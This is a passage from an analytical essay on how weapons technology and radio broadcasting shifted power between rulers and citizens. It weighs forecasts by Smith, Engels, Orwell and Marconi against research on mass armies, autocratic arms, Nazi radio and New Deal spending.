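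Muskets had a different effect, according to the usual account, which Hariri and Wingender summarize in *The Perils of Modern Arms*. Soldiers needed little training to use a musket, and muskets worked best when many men fired together, so victory took large armies. Large armies needed officials to collect taxes, find recruits and organize supplies. To pay for all this, rulers gave legal rights to lenders and representation to taxpayers.

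Adam Smith, the Scottish economist, considered how firearms affected the balance of power between nations rather than between ranks within one. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he argued that they favoured an "opulent and civilized" nation over a "poor and barbarous" one because they were expensive. A musket cost more than a javelin or a bow, a cannon cost more than a catapult and was heavier to move, and an army burned expensive powder even on parade. He thought this reversed the ancient pattern, in which rich states had struggled to defend themselves against poor invaders.

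Orwell, by contrast, counted the musket among his democratic weapons because it was cheap and simple. The two men disagreed partly because Smith compared the musket with the bow, while Orwell compared it with the bomber. Smith also counted the whole expense of a trained army with its artillery, while Orwell was thinking of how hard it was to make one gun. Smith was writing about rich and poor nations, and Orwell mainly about a people and its rulers. Only a prosperous treasury could supply muskets and powder to 100,000 men, but a farmer could still keep a musket over his door. Their labels are compatible as long as each is applied to the relationship its author was writing about.

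Orwell and Smith do disagree about rich and poor nations, because Orwell also thought that simple firearms had helped Boers and Moroccans resist industrial powers. Smith has the better evidence. Hariri and Wingender note that scholars widely cite superior arms as an important reason a few small European countries dominated the world from the sixteenth century until the Cold War. They examined 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 and found that states that started a war with better arms than their opponent won 89% of the time, while those that started with worse arms won 50%. The gap narrowed from 39 points to 29 after they accounted for differences in population, industry and military spending. Orwell's examples were real, and Ethiopia, which had bought modern rifles, destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, but such victories were unusual.

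Muskets gave little power to the men who carried them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) describes recruiters who looked for men poor enough to accept very low pay, and armies that punished desertion extremely harshly. Rulers could also hire foreigners. About half the Dutch Republic's soldiers came from abroad, as did more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. A ruler with money could therefore fight without recruiting many of his own subjects, and rulers made most of their concessions to lenders and taxpayers.

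Muskets probably helped the American and French revolutionaries, as Orwell believed. But infantry had carried muskets for well over a century under absolute monarchs, so cheap guns were not enough to cause a revolution.

### The mass-army bargain

Many social scientists think that ordinary people gained political rights partly because rulers came to need them as soldiers. A mass army is one that enlists a large share of a country's men, usually by conscription. The argument runs as follows:

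1. The dominant weapon works best in many hands, and a recruit can learn to use it quickly. A state that fields more men is more likely to win.
2. The state therefore needs recruits, and it needs taxes to feed and equip them.
3. People can withhold both. They can hide from the draft, desert, mutiny, or evade taxes.
4. A ruler can answer with force, but force takes men and money that he wants for the war. He may find it cheaper to offer something in return for service.
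5. Promises of pay or land are easy to break after the war. A vote is harder to take back, because voters can use it to defend what they have won.

The economist Henry Sidgwick explained in 1883 that mass armies usually rely on conscription because paying millions of men a market wage would require ruinous taxes. The political scientist Margaret Levi added that people contribute more willingly when they believe everyone else will, which gives a government a reason to stop the rich from buying their way out of service.

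The bargain fails if the recruits cannot refuse to serve, or if the ruler can replace them with hired foreigners or machines. It can also produce something other than democracy. In the 1940s the Chinese Communists recruited peasants while abolishing landlords' privileges, so their soldiers gained more equal standing but no competitive elections. Russia made conscription universal in 1874, but the tsar conceded an elected parliament only after the 1905 revolution.

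Some of the evidence does fit. In *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of explanations for democracy written to judge how automation might affect it, von Knebel (2026) notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Onorato and colleagues found that democratic great powers mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other great powers did, although their armies were no larger in absolute terms. That result could mean that service earned men the vote, or that men with a vote were more willing to serve.

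The sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed a measure of this dependence in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of the whole population that a state uses for military purposes. He expected inequality to fall when the ratio rose, since a state that needs most of its men has reason to treat them better.

In the middle of 1945 the United States had about 12.1 million people in its armed forces, or 8.6% of a population of about 140 million. In the early 2020s it had about 1.3 million people on active duty, or 0.4% of a population of about 335 million. The American government was still spending heavily on defence, but it now needed the service of one resident in about 260 rather than one in 12.

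Smith reported a common estimate that a European nation of his time could not keep more than one in a hundred of its inhabitants as soldiers without ruining itself. The estimate was reasonable for the armies he knew but far too low for those of the twentieth century.

### Rifles and railways

Andreski believed that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible. Breech-loading rifles, which loaded from the rear, did spread quickly. Prussian soldiers who carried them could fire three to five times as fast as men with muzzle-loaders, and could reload lying down. Other governments took notice after Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 all but a few had adopted the weapon, according to Hariri and Wingender.

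Onorato and colleagues give more credit to railways. Before railways, an army had to carry its food by wagon or take it from nearby farms. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could carry men, food and ammunition to armies of millions, and the telegraph let generals command them. France made the first major military use of railways in Italy in 1859.

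They tested this idea with records of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table gives their averages for years when a great power was at war, excluding reserves and colonial troops.

| Century | Average army | Average share of population | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

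Armies grew in every century, but the average share of the population serving in them hardly changed until the twentieth. Sweden's share was 19% in 1632, but the foreign soldiers in its army inflate that figure.

Onorato and colleagues then compared each country with itself before and after three dates: 1789 (the start of the French Revolution), 1859, and 1970 (when cruise missiles became practical). They had 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war. After 1859, armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the mobilized share was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, the share fell by 2 points, roughly to its level before 1859. They found no significant change after 1789.

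A more direct test of the effect of railways added the length of each country's track. Each extra 1,000 kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Controlling for track length and cruise missiles almost eliminated the jump in army size after 1859. More than half of the jump in the share of the population mobilized remained, however, so railways explain army size better than they explain that share.

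Governments that wanted large armies might also have built more track, which would make railways look more important than they were. Onorato and colleagues answer by citing the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to nationalize their railways, and that those that nationalized then built less track than those that left railways in private hands. That removes much of the worry. The results also held when they excluded the First World War, but changed materially when they excluded both world wars. Only Britain had a long enough unbroken record to search for turning points, and the search picked out 1914 and 1954, not 1859. Railways made it possible to supply armies of millions, but governments did not raise armies that large until the world wars.

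These findings count against the common view that the French Revolution created the mass army by inventing the "nation in arms". France ordered a *levée en masse*, a call-up of the whole nation, in 1793, and for a short time few men could use their wealth to avoid service. But this was an emergency measure, and Napoleon returned to a system in which the rich could pay substitutes. France abolished substitution only in 1872. Careful local studies of the call-up have found less patriotic fervour than the speeches in Paris suggest. The published version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), repeats that there is little evidence of a turning point in levels of mobilization.

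The Revolution may still have mattered in ways this test would miss. Onorato and colleagues suggest that conservative governments, which returned to power after 1815, may have stopped using nationalism to raise troops, which would lower the average for the years after 1789. They also used literacy as a stand-in for nationalism, reasoning that schools teach national loyalty. Literacy alone had no clear effect, but it was associated with greater mobilization where railways were extensive, so people's willingness to fight for their country may have mattered most once governments could feed them at the front.

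The history of conscription also supports this. Several great powers drafted men in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but allowed exemptions or substitutes for the better off. Austria ended these privileges in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Italy in 1907. Prussia formally did so in 1813, although wealthier Prussians still found ways to avoid service. In most countries, governments began drafting the middle classes after the railway had made very large armies practical.

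### Engels on barricades

Friedrich Engels had served in the Prussian artillery and fought for the rebels in the Baden uprising of 1849. In his 1895 introduction to Karl Marx's *The Class Struggles in France*, he warned socialists that street fighting of the kind seen in 1848 was largely out of date.

He gave practical reasons. The army's new magazine rifle had four times the range of the 1848 gun and, by his estimate, fired ten times as fast and ten times as accurately. One modern shell could wreck a barricade. Railways could more than double a garrison within a day, and the long straight streets of the new city districts gave soldiers a clear line of fire. Rebels had once made their own ammunition from powder and lead, but each type of rifle now needed its own factory-made cartridges, so a captured rifle was useless without the right ones.

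Rifles were cheap enough for an army to issue one to every man, but the supply of ammunition was a bottleneck. The smuggling Orwell had in mind could help a people fighting a distant empire, who might have months to bring in cartridges, but it was little use to workers in Paris or Berlin who needed them the same day.

Engels thought street fighting could still succeed, but only if future rebels had some other advantage to make up for their worse position. Even in 1848, he thought, barricades had worked mainly by making soldiers hesitate to fire.

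In *Anti-Dühring* (1878), Engels had been more hopeful about the same armies. He expected competition between states to force them to conscript more and more men, and so to teach the whole people to use weapons. Once workers and peasants had a political will of their own, he thought, the soldiers would stop obeying. Conscripts could then bring down a government by refusing to use their rifles, even though armed civilians faced worse odds than before.

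### Tanks, aircraft and the price of repression

A tank costs far more than a musket but does far more damage per dollar and per soldier, as Hariri and Wingender point out. The standard infantry weapon also became better value. An assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times what a flintlock did in the first half of the nineteenth century, according to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*. A ruler with modern arms can therefore repress a population with fewer loyal men and a smaller budget. He has less need to trade rights for taxes and recruits, and less reason to fear a crowd.

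The cost of getting people to obey matters more to a government than the price of a single machine, which Orwell stressed. High prices do matter for rebels, who cannot buy their own tanks.

Scholars disagree about when machines ended the need for mass armies. When Orwell wrote in 1945, tanks and aircraft had improved rapidly for two decades, yet the largest armies in history were still in the field. Onorato and colleagues argue that the petrol engine mostly amplified the effect of railways by making big armies easier to supply. They date the decline of mass armies to weapons that strike accurately from a distance. Great powers that had acquired cruise missiles mobilized a share of their population at least 1.3 percentage points smaller, and the result was similar when the researchers used nuclear weapons as the measure instead. This evidence is thinner than their evidence on railways because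 few great-power wars have taken place since 1970.

In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) studied how modern weapons affect politics inside a country. They traced the spread of 29 weapons technologies, from muskets and machine guns to jet fighters and combat helicopters, through all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. Their score gives a country one point for every technology its forces used or had replaced with something better. It records whether a state had a weapon but not how many it owned. This omission matters less than it might seem because armies tend to re-equip quickly once they start. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had two million of them within five years.

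The best-armed autocracies were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies in any given year than the worst-armed, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023). Scientia reports a 14-point difference over ten years. Among autocracies with similar income per head, those with better than median arms were about half as likely to democratize as the rest.

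Hariri and Wingender think repression explains much of this. Popular uprisings contributed to two-thirds of successful democratizations in the period they studied, so a ruler who can defeat uprisings removes a common route to democracy. Their 2025 article, which uses updated data and compares the years before and after a resistance movement began, supports that explanation. One year after a movement began, the probability of democratization had risen by 15 percentage points in autocracies with less advanced arms. Where arms were more advanced, the rise was small, might have been due to chance, and vanished after the first year. Advanced arms also reduced every other kind of regime change except military coups, as one would expect if the danger to rulers came from the men who controlled the weapons.

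### Do the weapons cause the difference?

A dictator who buys more weapons might also be harder to remove for other reasons, such as a loyal party or oil wealth. Hariri and Wingender therefore needed cases where weapons were acquired for reasons unrelated to the ruler, much as Rubin needed cases where presses were set up for reasons unrelated to a town's religion.

The study predicted how well armed each country would be in each year from how far other countries had adopted the weapons, giving more weight to nearby countries. Weapons tend to spread from neighbour to neighbour, so a state surrounded by countries with modern artillery will probably acquire it soon, whatever its ruler is like. Autocracies that were predicted to be well armed democratized less often.

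The method assumes that neighbours' weapons affect a country's politics only by changing the country's own weapons. This could easily be false, because well-armed neighbours may start wars, trade more or be richer, and any of these could affect whether a dictatorship survives. Hariri and Wingender therefore checked whether their measure of neighbours' arms was related to income, trade, wars or military disputes, and found no sign that it was.

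In 2023 Sen, Maitra and Cameron reproduced the main results from the original data and code in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, written for the Institute for Replication. They then gave less weight to older weapons, so that in the year 2000 a weapon adopted in 1900 counted for a hundredth as much as one adopted in 1999. The estimates stayed close to the originals, though some were less certain. Leaving out one country, one decade or one region at a time also made little difference.

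Sen and colleagues had a reservation about the check on neighbours' arms. They shuffled the measure at random 1,000 times and counted how often chance alone produced a link as strong as the real one. This happened once for income per head, 21 times for wars, and never for trade or military disputes. Taken literally, these results mean that neighbours' arms were related to all four, which the original check was supposed to rule out. Sen and colleagues said only that the checks were "somewhat less clear" than before. They shuffled the finished measure because rebuilding it 1,000 times would have taken their computers about ten days. This shortcut can exaggerate how unlikely a link is if it breaks up the long runs of similar years in each country's data.

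The link between advanced arms and lasting autocracies therefore looks solid. Whether the arms cause all of it depends on an assumption that the replication made somewhat less secure.

In a second paper, Hariri and Wingender asked why other regions had not followed Western Europe's path to democracy. In Western Europe, weapons and civilian industry developed together. Krupp made steel before it made guns, and Henry Bessemer developed his process for cheap steel because he wanted better artillery. Workers and businessmen therefore grew richer and better organized at about the same time as governments gained firepower. Elsewhere, rulers could import guns decades before their countries had the factories, schools and cities that had strengthened European societies.

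*Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, the researchers' own summary of their Journal of Politics paper, calls this mismatch a "coercive imbalance" and dates it to at least 1850. They found that it led to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies. In 2010 the poorest countries had a lower income per head than the richest countries had in 1820, yet on average they had adopted as many weapons technologies as the rich group had by the 1960s. The second paper also relies on the geographical spread of arms to separate cause from effect, so the doubts about neighbours' weapons apply to it too.

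### Armed citizens and democracy

The evidence that guns in private hands protect democracies is weak, even if rulers' weapons protect autocracies. Von Knebel cites research that found little correlation across countries between a heavily armed population and democracy. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO aircraft to help them overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi in 2011.

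Defenders of private arms reply that citizens only have to make repression difficult or damaging enough that a ruler prefers to compromise, even if they could not win. A simple comparison of countries cannot rule this out, since frightened rulers may confiscate guns and secure ones may tolerate them. Von Knebel still doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy, and gives more weight to rulers' need for soldiers and taxes.

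That doubt seems to conflict with the finding that uprisings contributed to most democratizations. The two are easier to reconcile if private guns were seldom the reason an uprising succeeded. In Hariri and Wingender's results, success depended on the weakness of the ruler's arsenal. In Petrograd in February 1917, the tsar had rifles, machine guns and a large garrison, but he lost the city when the garrison changed sides.

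### How far the evidence supports Orwell's rule

Autocrats with tanks, aircraft and other advanced arms are harder to remove than those without them, so Orwell was right about the direction of the effect in this important case. Hariri and Wingender quote his rule with approval and argue that representative government took hold in Western Europe just when cheap small arms had replaced expensive cavalry.

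His explanation is less satisfactory. Cheap weapons served absolute monarchs as well as revolutionaries, and rifles helped soldiers clear barricades as well as helping conscripts bargain with their rulers. The number of cooperative people a ruler needs to fight and govern seems to matter most. A cheap weapon gives ordinary people much more power when it takes many people to use it than when a small loyal force can use it against them. Price still matters to rebels, and to poor states facing rich ones, as Smith saw.

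Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favor despotism also fails to describe whole ages. Weapons are expensive today, yet more people live under democratic governments than ever before, and democracies have grown as a share of all governments. Several rich democracies own the world's most advanced arsenals. Hariri and Wingender's findings concern autocracies that might become democratic, and do not show that buying tanks turns a democracy into a dictatorship.

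Weapons can also become cheaper again. Burilkov's *The democratisation of asymmetry* describes how precision-guided missiles, on which powerful militaries once had a near-monopoly, have reached groups such as the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia in Yemen. This gives armed groups more power against states, but it may not give more power to the people those groups govern.

### Scoring the forecasts

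Smith wrote when muskets had been in general use for more than a century, so his forecast does not count as contemporary under the fifty-year limit, but it was right. Twenty years after he wrote, Russia had annexed the Crimean khanate and steppe horsemen no longer threatened Europe. A hundred years after he wrote, Britain ruled India and European armies were about to divide up most of Africa. His reasoning was also sound, though wealth brought industry and organization as well as guns. Since then, poor countries have been able to buy modern arms within decades of their invention, which has weakened the advantage he described.

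Engels's 1895 warning falls within the limit. Armies had widely adopted magazine rifles by the early 1890s, so the dates for checking it are around 1910 and 1990. It was right at both dates. Russian troops crushed the Moscow uprising of December 1905 with artillery, and Soviet tanks crushed the Budapest uprising of 1956. Urban revolts generally succeeded where soldiers refused to fight or joined the rebels, as in Petrograd in 1917 and Bucharest in 1989. Engels had allowed for this when he described how barricades affected soldiers' nerves. By 1956 tanks mattered more than rifles, but his reasoning still applied. Rebels based in the countryside have won wars, as in China and Cuba, but Engels was writing about cities.

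In 1878 he forecast that conscripts would turn on their rulers. Twenty years later Europe's conscript armies were still obedient, but after a century the forecast had proved partly right. Russian and German soldiers and sailors brought down their monarchies in 1917 and 1918. In most countries, though, conscripts went on obeying, including in the summer of 1914, when socialists had hoped they would refuse.

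Orwell was judging the past when he wrote about muskets and rifles, but his warning about tanks and bombers was a forecast. States had widely adopted both weapons by about 1940, so the hundred-year mark falls in about 2040. By 1960 the warning was partly right about rulers and subjects. Tanks had kept Hungary's government in power, but West Germany, Italy and Japan had become democracies after military defeat. In Hariri and Wingender's data, most of the difference between well-armed and poorly armed autocracies arose before the Second World War and after 1989, and little of it during the Cold War.

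## Radio

Modern weapons let a ruler govern with fewer cooperative people, but he still needs some, and radio gave rulers and their opponents a new way to win people over. The Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi developed practical long-range radio signalling in the mid-1890s. For about twenty years people used it mainly as a wireless telegraph, with operators sending each other messages in Morse code. Regular broadcasts of speech and music began around 1920, and within fifteen years nearly everyone who used radio could only listen.

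### Forecasts from 1912 to 1933

Marconi said in a magazine interview that wireless would "make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous", but he did not explain why (Narodny 1912, *Marconi's Plans for the World*). Much of the interview is about sending electric power without wires, which Marconi expected within two generations. He thought governments would have to own the huge generating stations, and that railways, ships and mills would then pass into public ownership too.

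Marconi expected the price of sending a word across the Atlantic to fall from 25 cents to two or three, because a cable cost $4 million and he could equip a station on each side for less than $150,000. He also expected the competing wireless companies to merge into "one international wireless union", although the low cost of stations might have suggested many owners. *Around-the-World Wireless*, by his chief engineer in America, Sammis (1912), described plans for a chain of high-power Marconi stations encircling the earth.

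Before the First World War, thousands of American amateurs, many still at school, built their own radio sets and exchanged messages with strangers without paying a telegraph company. The historian Susan Douglas, in *Inventing American Broadcasting* (1987), found that they thought of the air as open territory that neither the navy nor a private firm could own, and they hoped it would stay open.

By 1932 radio was no longer an open medium in most countries, and the German playwright Brecht (1932), in *The radio as a communications apparatus*, proposed to open it again. He wrote that radio would be a superb means of public communication if "it knew how to receive as well as to transmit", in the translation quoted in Purple Motes' *from mass media to communication* (2010). He wanted listeners to become suppliers of programmes. He also thought radio had been invented before society was ready for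 it and so had to wait for a public.

On 25 March 1933, Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, told German radio officials that they held the most modern instrument in existence for influencing the masses. He added that radio would eventually replace the press, though "one should not say this out loud" (Goebbels, 1933, *Two Speeches on the Tasks of the Reich Ministry for Public Enlightenment*). That August, in *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power* (Goebbels, 1933), he compared radio with the printing press before the Reformation and claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio and the aeroplane. He called for tighter, centralized control of broadcasting and a cheap receiver that would help to double the audience. But he did not think that controlling broadcasting was enough. He had told the radio officials in March to avoid being boring at all costs, and warned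 that people would desert the regime if the officials did their job badly.

### From many senders to few

Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, and early transmitters spread their signals over a wide band. Marconi told Narodny that tuning had solved the problem, citing three receivers on a single wire that had picked up messages from Germany, France and England at the same time. Tuning did let more stations work side by side, but only up to a limit, so somebody still had to decide who could send, on which frequency and with how much power. Interference made these decisions necessary, but politics determined who won and who lost.

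In the United States, amateurs were the first to lose out. After the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, Marconi urged stricter laws to control their messages, according to a magazine page from that June in GG Archives' *Marconi & the Titanic*. His company competed with amateurs for the air, so he had a stake in those laws. In August Congress required every sender to hold a licence and confined amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres and below, which engineers considered nearly useless over long distances. About ten years later amateurs used those wavelengths to send signals across the Atlantic. Interference justified dividing up the air, but Congress did not have to give amateurs what looked like the worst part.

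For a short time, radio broadcasting attracted many new senders. By the end of 1922 more than 500 American stations were on the air, and their owners included newspapers, department stores, colleges and churches. Listeners bought sets that could only receive. A simple receiver was cheap, while a transmitter that could reach a whole city cost far more and needed skilled staff, so manufacturers had a mass market only for receivers.

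Stations also needed money for programmes. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, said in 1922 that it was inconceivable to let radio drown in advertising chatter, but a New York station began selling airtime that summer. Advertising gave stations a reason to join networks, because a concert costs the same to stage whether one station carries it or fifty, and advertisers pay more to reach more people. NBC started in 1926 and CBS in 1927. These economic pressures were as strong as they were only because the government let stations fund themselves through advertising.

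In 1926 a court ruled that Hoover had no power to assign frequencies, and new stations crowded onto the air. Congress responded in 1927 by creating a commission that could refuse licences. The commission reassigned frequencies the next year, and the media historian Robert McChesney has argued that it gave the best ones to commercial stations and squeezed out many college stations. The commission had to remove some stations to stop the interference, but it could have chosen different ones or made more stations share a frequency at different hours.

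Under a 1904 law, nobody in Britain could send or receive radio signals without a licence from the Post Office. In 1922 the Post Office persuaded the makers of radio sets to form one British Broadcasting Company instead of licensing rivals, and listeners paid for it through an annual fee. The company became a public corporation in 1927 and carried no advertising. Funding by fee protected the BBC from advertisers more than from ministers. During the General Strike of 1926, the prime minister spoke on the radio but the leader of the opposition did not.

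In 1923 and 1924 the German state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies, which at first chose their own programmes. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) describes how they lost this independence. Within months a single news agency was producing all political news. The interior minister warned in 1924 that uncontrolled political broadcasts could sway the masses, and the state took a majority stake in the agency. In 1926 the government banned political content, and in 1929 it reintroduced it, slanted in its own favour. In the second half of 1932 it put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered them all to carry a daily "Government Hour".

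Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over a centralized radio system that his opponents had built, partly to keep people like him off the air. His government then set out to enlarge the audience. The People's Receiver went on sale that August for 76 Reichsmarks, still a considerable sum for a poor household, according to German History Intersections' *Radio* (1933). By Adena and colleagues' figures, the share of German households with a set rose from a third in 1934 to 65% in 1938, which enlarged the audience without adding broadcasters.

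All three countries faced the same problem of interference, but the United States ended up with hundreds of licensed stations and two dominant networks, Britain with one public corporation, and Germany with a ministry in charge. The literary scholar Pratt credits Brecht with recognizing that one-way mass media were a political and social development, not a technical necessity. This is right about who held the transmitters but less convincing about one-way listening, which the price of transmitters and the crowded frequencies would have encouraged under almost any government.

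### How signal strength isolates radio's effect

People who owned radios in the 1930s were richer and more urban than people who did not, so a simple comparison of how the two groups voted reveals little about what they heard. Economists get round this by studying the signal instead of the listener:

1. They find out where each transmitter stood, how powerful it was and which frequency it used.
2. They use an engineering model to calculate how strong its signal would have been in each town, given the distance and any hills in between.
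3. They check that places with a stronger signal had more listeners.
4. They compare politics in places that were alike except for the signal.

A ridge between a town and a transmitter blocks broadcasts, but there is no obvious reason it would otherwise change how the town votes. Estimating radio's political effect from such differences in reception fails if something else that affects politics also varies with reception.

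Because much of Germany is flat, Adena and colleagues relied on distance from the transmitters as well as hills for differences in signal strength. The transmitters stood in or beside big cities, where politics differed regardless of radio, so the researchers adjusted for population, unemployment, religion, earlier votes and distance to the nearest city of at least 50,000 people, and compared districts within the same electoral region. They also tested whether signal strength from 1928 to 1933 was related to the results of elections held before radio became political. Of 120 such tests, 4 were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 6 or so expected by chance.

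### German radio before and after January 1933

Between 1929 and January 1933 German radio favoured the government and almost shut out the Nazis. Their officials appeared on air four times in ten years. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March 1933 they appeared 28 times, and 16 of those appearances were by Hitler, who had never spoken on the radio before. The transmitters hardly changed in those weeks, so the German case helps separate the effect of what was broadcast from the effect of radio's reach.

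Radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed after the Nazis took control of broadcasting. Adena and colleagues estimate that the Nazis, who won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930, would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9%, and would have won 41.0% without it. The reversal also appears when the researchers hold each district's signal fixed at its level in any one year, which makes it unlikely that new transmitters, rather than new programmes, caused it.

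These "without radio" figures are extrapolated beyond the data, since even the district with the fewest subscriptions in 1931 had more than four per 100 households. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. This is also true of the estimate that radio persuaded 58% of the people who joined the Nazi party in the first months of Hitler's rule, which looks very high.

Radio explains only about a quarter of the Nazi Party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933. By March, the government had arrested Communist leaders and suspended most civil liberties. The pro-government broadcasts of 1930 also seem to have persuaded 37% of their audience, compared with 10% for the Nazi broadcasts of 1933. That comparison overstates how much more persuasive the Weimar government was, because it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. The Nazis also targeted poor workers,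 many of whom had no radio.

Adena and colleagues also compared antisemitism across cities. Where the radio signal in 1937 was stronger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between places), the authorities deported about 21% more Jews before 1942, a period when many deportations still began with a neighbour's denunciation. Readers there also sent 22% more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The effect was several times larger in towns whose inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns that had a Jewish community at that time and did not attack it, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Some listeners evidently trusted the regime less after hearing the propaganda.

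### Radio and American voters

American listeners could use what they heard on the radio against the people in office. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, studied the Federal Emergency Relief Administration, which spent $3.6 billion on the unemployed and poor from 1933 to 1935. At its peak the program reached about 16% of Americans. State governors divided the money among counties. Radio ownership ranged from 63% of households in New Jersey to 5% in Mississippi.

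Strömberg reasons that governors who wanted votes would send more money to counties with more radio listeners. In the early 1920s, many farmers had no daily newspaper and would never have heard a politician's promise to help them, so the promise would have won few votes. Once they had radios, they could learn who had promised what and who had delivered.

*Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, a working paper by Strömberg (1999), estimates that each extra percentage point of households with a radio raised a county's relief money by 0.62%, and that an increase of one standard deviation raised it by 11%. Nearly all of this effect came from voters who could respond to promises, and only about a tenth from higher turnout. Radio owners' higher incomes do not explain the effect, because richer counties received less relief. Leaving income out of the calculation made the effect of radio look smaller.

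Radio in this case decentralized power by giving voters more power over governors, even though few Americans could broadcast. Among voters, it shifted power toward those with radios. In Strömberg's model a governor has a fixed budget, so spending more on radio listeners means spending less on people without radios.

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, used American radio to attack President Franklin Roosevelt, whom he had at first supported. He mixed demands for economic reform with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, reports that 30 million people listened to him each week in the 1930s. When CBS dropped Coughlin in 1931, he bought time on other stations. A German whom the government kept off the air could not do the same.

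Wang used differences in radio signal caused by hills and valleys. Where exposure to Coughlin was one standard deviation higher, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about two percentage points lower, according to *Tianyi Wang*, a profile by Sciencenews.dk. The effect was larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin left the air. Places with more exposure were also more likely to form a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund. Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states in 1936, so a very popular broadcaster could reduce a president's vote without threatening his hold on office.

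### Broadcasts from London and Moscow

A dictator can seize every transmitter in his own country, but people may still hear foreign broadcasts. *War of the Waves* (2020), by Stefano Gagliarducci and three other economists, studies the BBC's broadcasts to Italy during the German occupation. The signals bounced off an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and sunspots change how well that layer reflects them, so reception varied from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. The paper finds that better reception led to more political violence between the resistance and the Nazi-Fascist forces. It concludes that the BBC helped resistance groups coordinate but had no lasting effect in motivating the wider population against the regime.

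The Soviet government had less competition. Local stations received long-wave broadcasts and sent them by wire to loudspeakers in homes, so most households could hear only one programme. The political scientist Gehlbach notes in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* that the speakers had no volume control and that many families turned them off at night. Long-wave signals travel along the ground and carry further over some soils than others. Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth (2026) used this variation in *Transmitting Terror* to compare places with good and bad reception in the 1920s and 1930s.

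Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, the police made about 40% more arrests, and the share of prisoners they executed was 20% higher. After Stalin's death, the authorities overturned substantially more sentences from areas with good reception. These areas also had fewer recruits to the secret police and more purges of its officers. Mehmood and colleagues infer that radio made it easier for Moscow to coordinate repression and to watch its own agents. Their working paper is recent, and other researchers have had little time to test it. If the finding holds up, radio shifted power from the local police to Moscow as well as from citizens to the state.

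Control of the transmitter explains most of the differences among these cases. Weimar ministers used German radio against the Nazis, and within months Hitler was using the same transmitters for them. American politicians had to compete for airtime and votes, so listeners benefited. Italians could hear the BBC because the German occupiers did not control its transmitter. Control did not guarantee that listeners believed the broadcasts, as in German towns without a history of pogroms. Most of the effects on elections were a few percentage points.

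The number of transmitters is a poor guide to how many people control them. The United States had thousands of radio stations by the 1990s, but 610 of them carried the conservative host Rush Limbaugh's daily show in 1993, according to Pienkny. Pienkny also found that counties more exposed to conservative talk radio then moved towards the Republicans.

### Wu's cycle

In *The Master Switch* (2010), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that information industries tend to follow a cycle. A new medium starts out open to hobbyists and small firms, and then a single company or a cartel closes it, often with the government's help and the promise of a better product. It stays closed until a new invention or a government opens it again. His main examples include American radio, the telephone and film.

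English printing went from closed to open. The Stationers' Company lost its near-monopoly when Parliament let the law on licensing books lapse in 1695. Presses then spread to provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. Wu could answer that this was the part of the cycle in which a closed industry opens. But if every closing and every opening counts as a stage of the cycle, no history could contradict it. The useful part of his claim is the narrower point that an open beginning, such as American amateurs had in radio before 1912, is weak evidence that a medium will stay open.

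Wu's cycle is also less regular than it sounds. British radio was never open in the way American radio was, because the Post Office controlled licences before broadcasting began. German radio became closed because ministers feared extremists, not because a cartel sold a better product. Wu's account fits the United States best, where private companies had the most freedom to act.

### Scoring the forecasts

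Ships and governments were using wireless telegraphy widely by about 1910, so the dates for judging the forecasts of 1912 are about 1930 and 2010. Broadcasting became common around 1930, so its dates are about 1950 and 2030.

Marconi's forecast about war was wrong. The First World War began less than two years after the interview, and navies used wireless to direct their fleets. In 1945 Orwell remarked that the hopes for radio had been reversed.

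Marconi forecast public ownership within two generations, or by the 1960s. By then he was partly right, though not for the reason he gave. Britain had nationalized its railways and electricity, the United States mostly had not, and nobody was lighting cities with wireless power. The single international wireless company he predicted never appeared. The American navy did not want foreigners to control its communications, and in 1919 it encouraged General Electric to buy out Marconi's American business. Marconi had seen that cheap equipment could still lead to concentration, but he overlooked how much governments would care who owned wireless.

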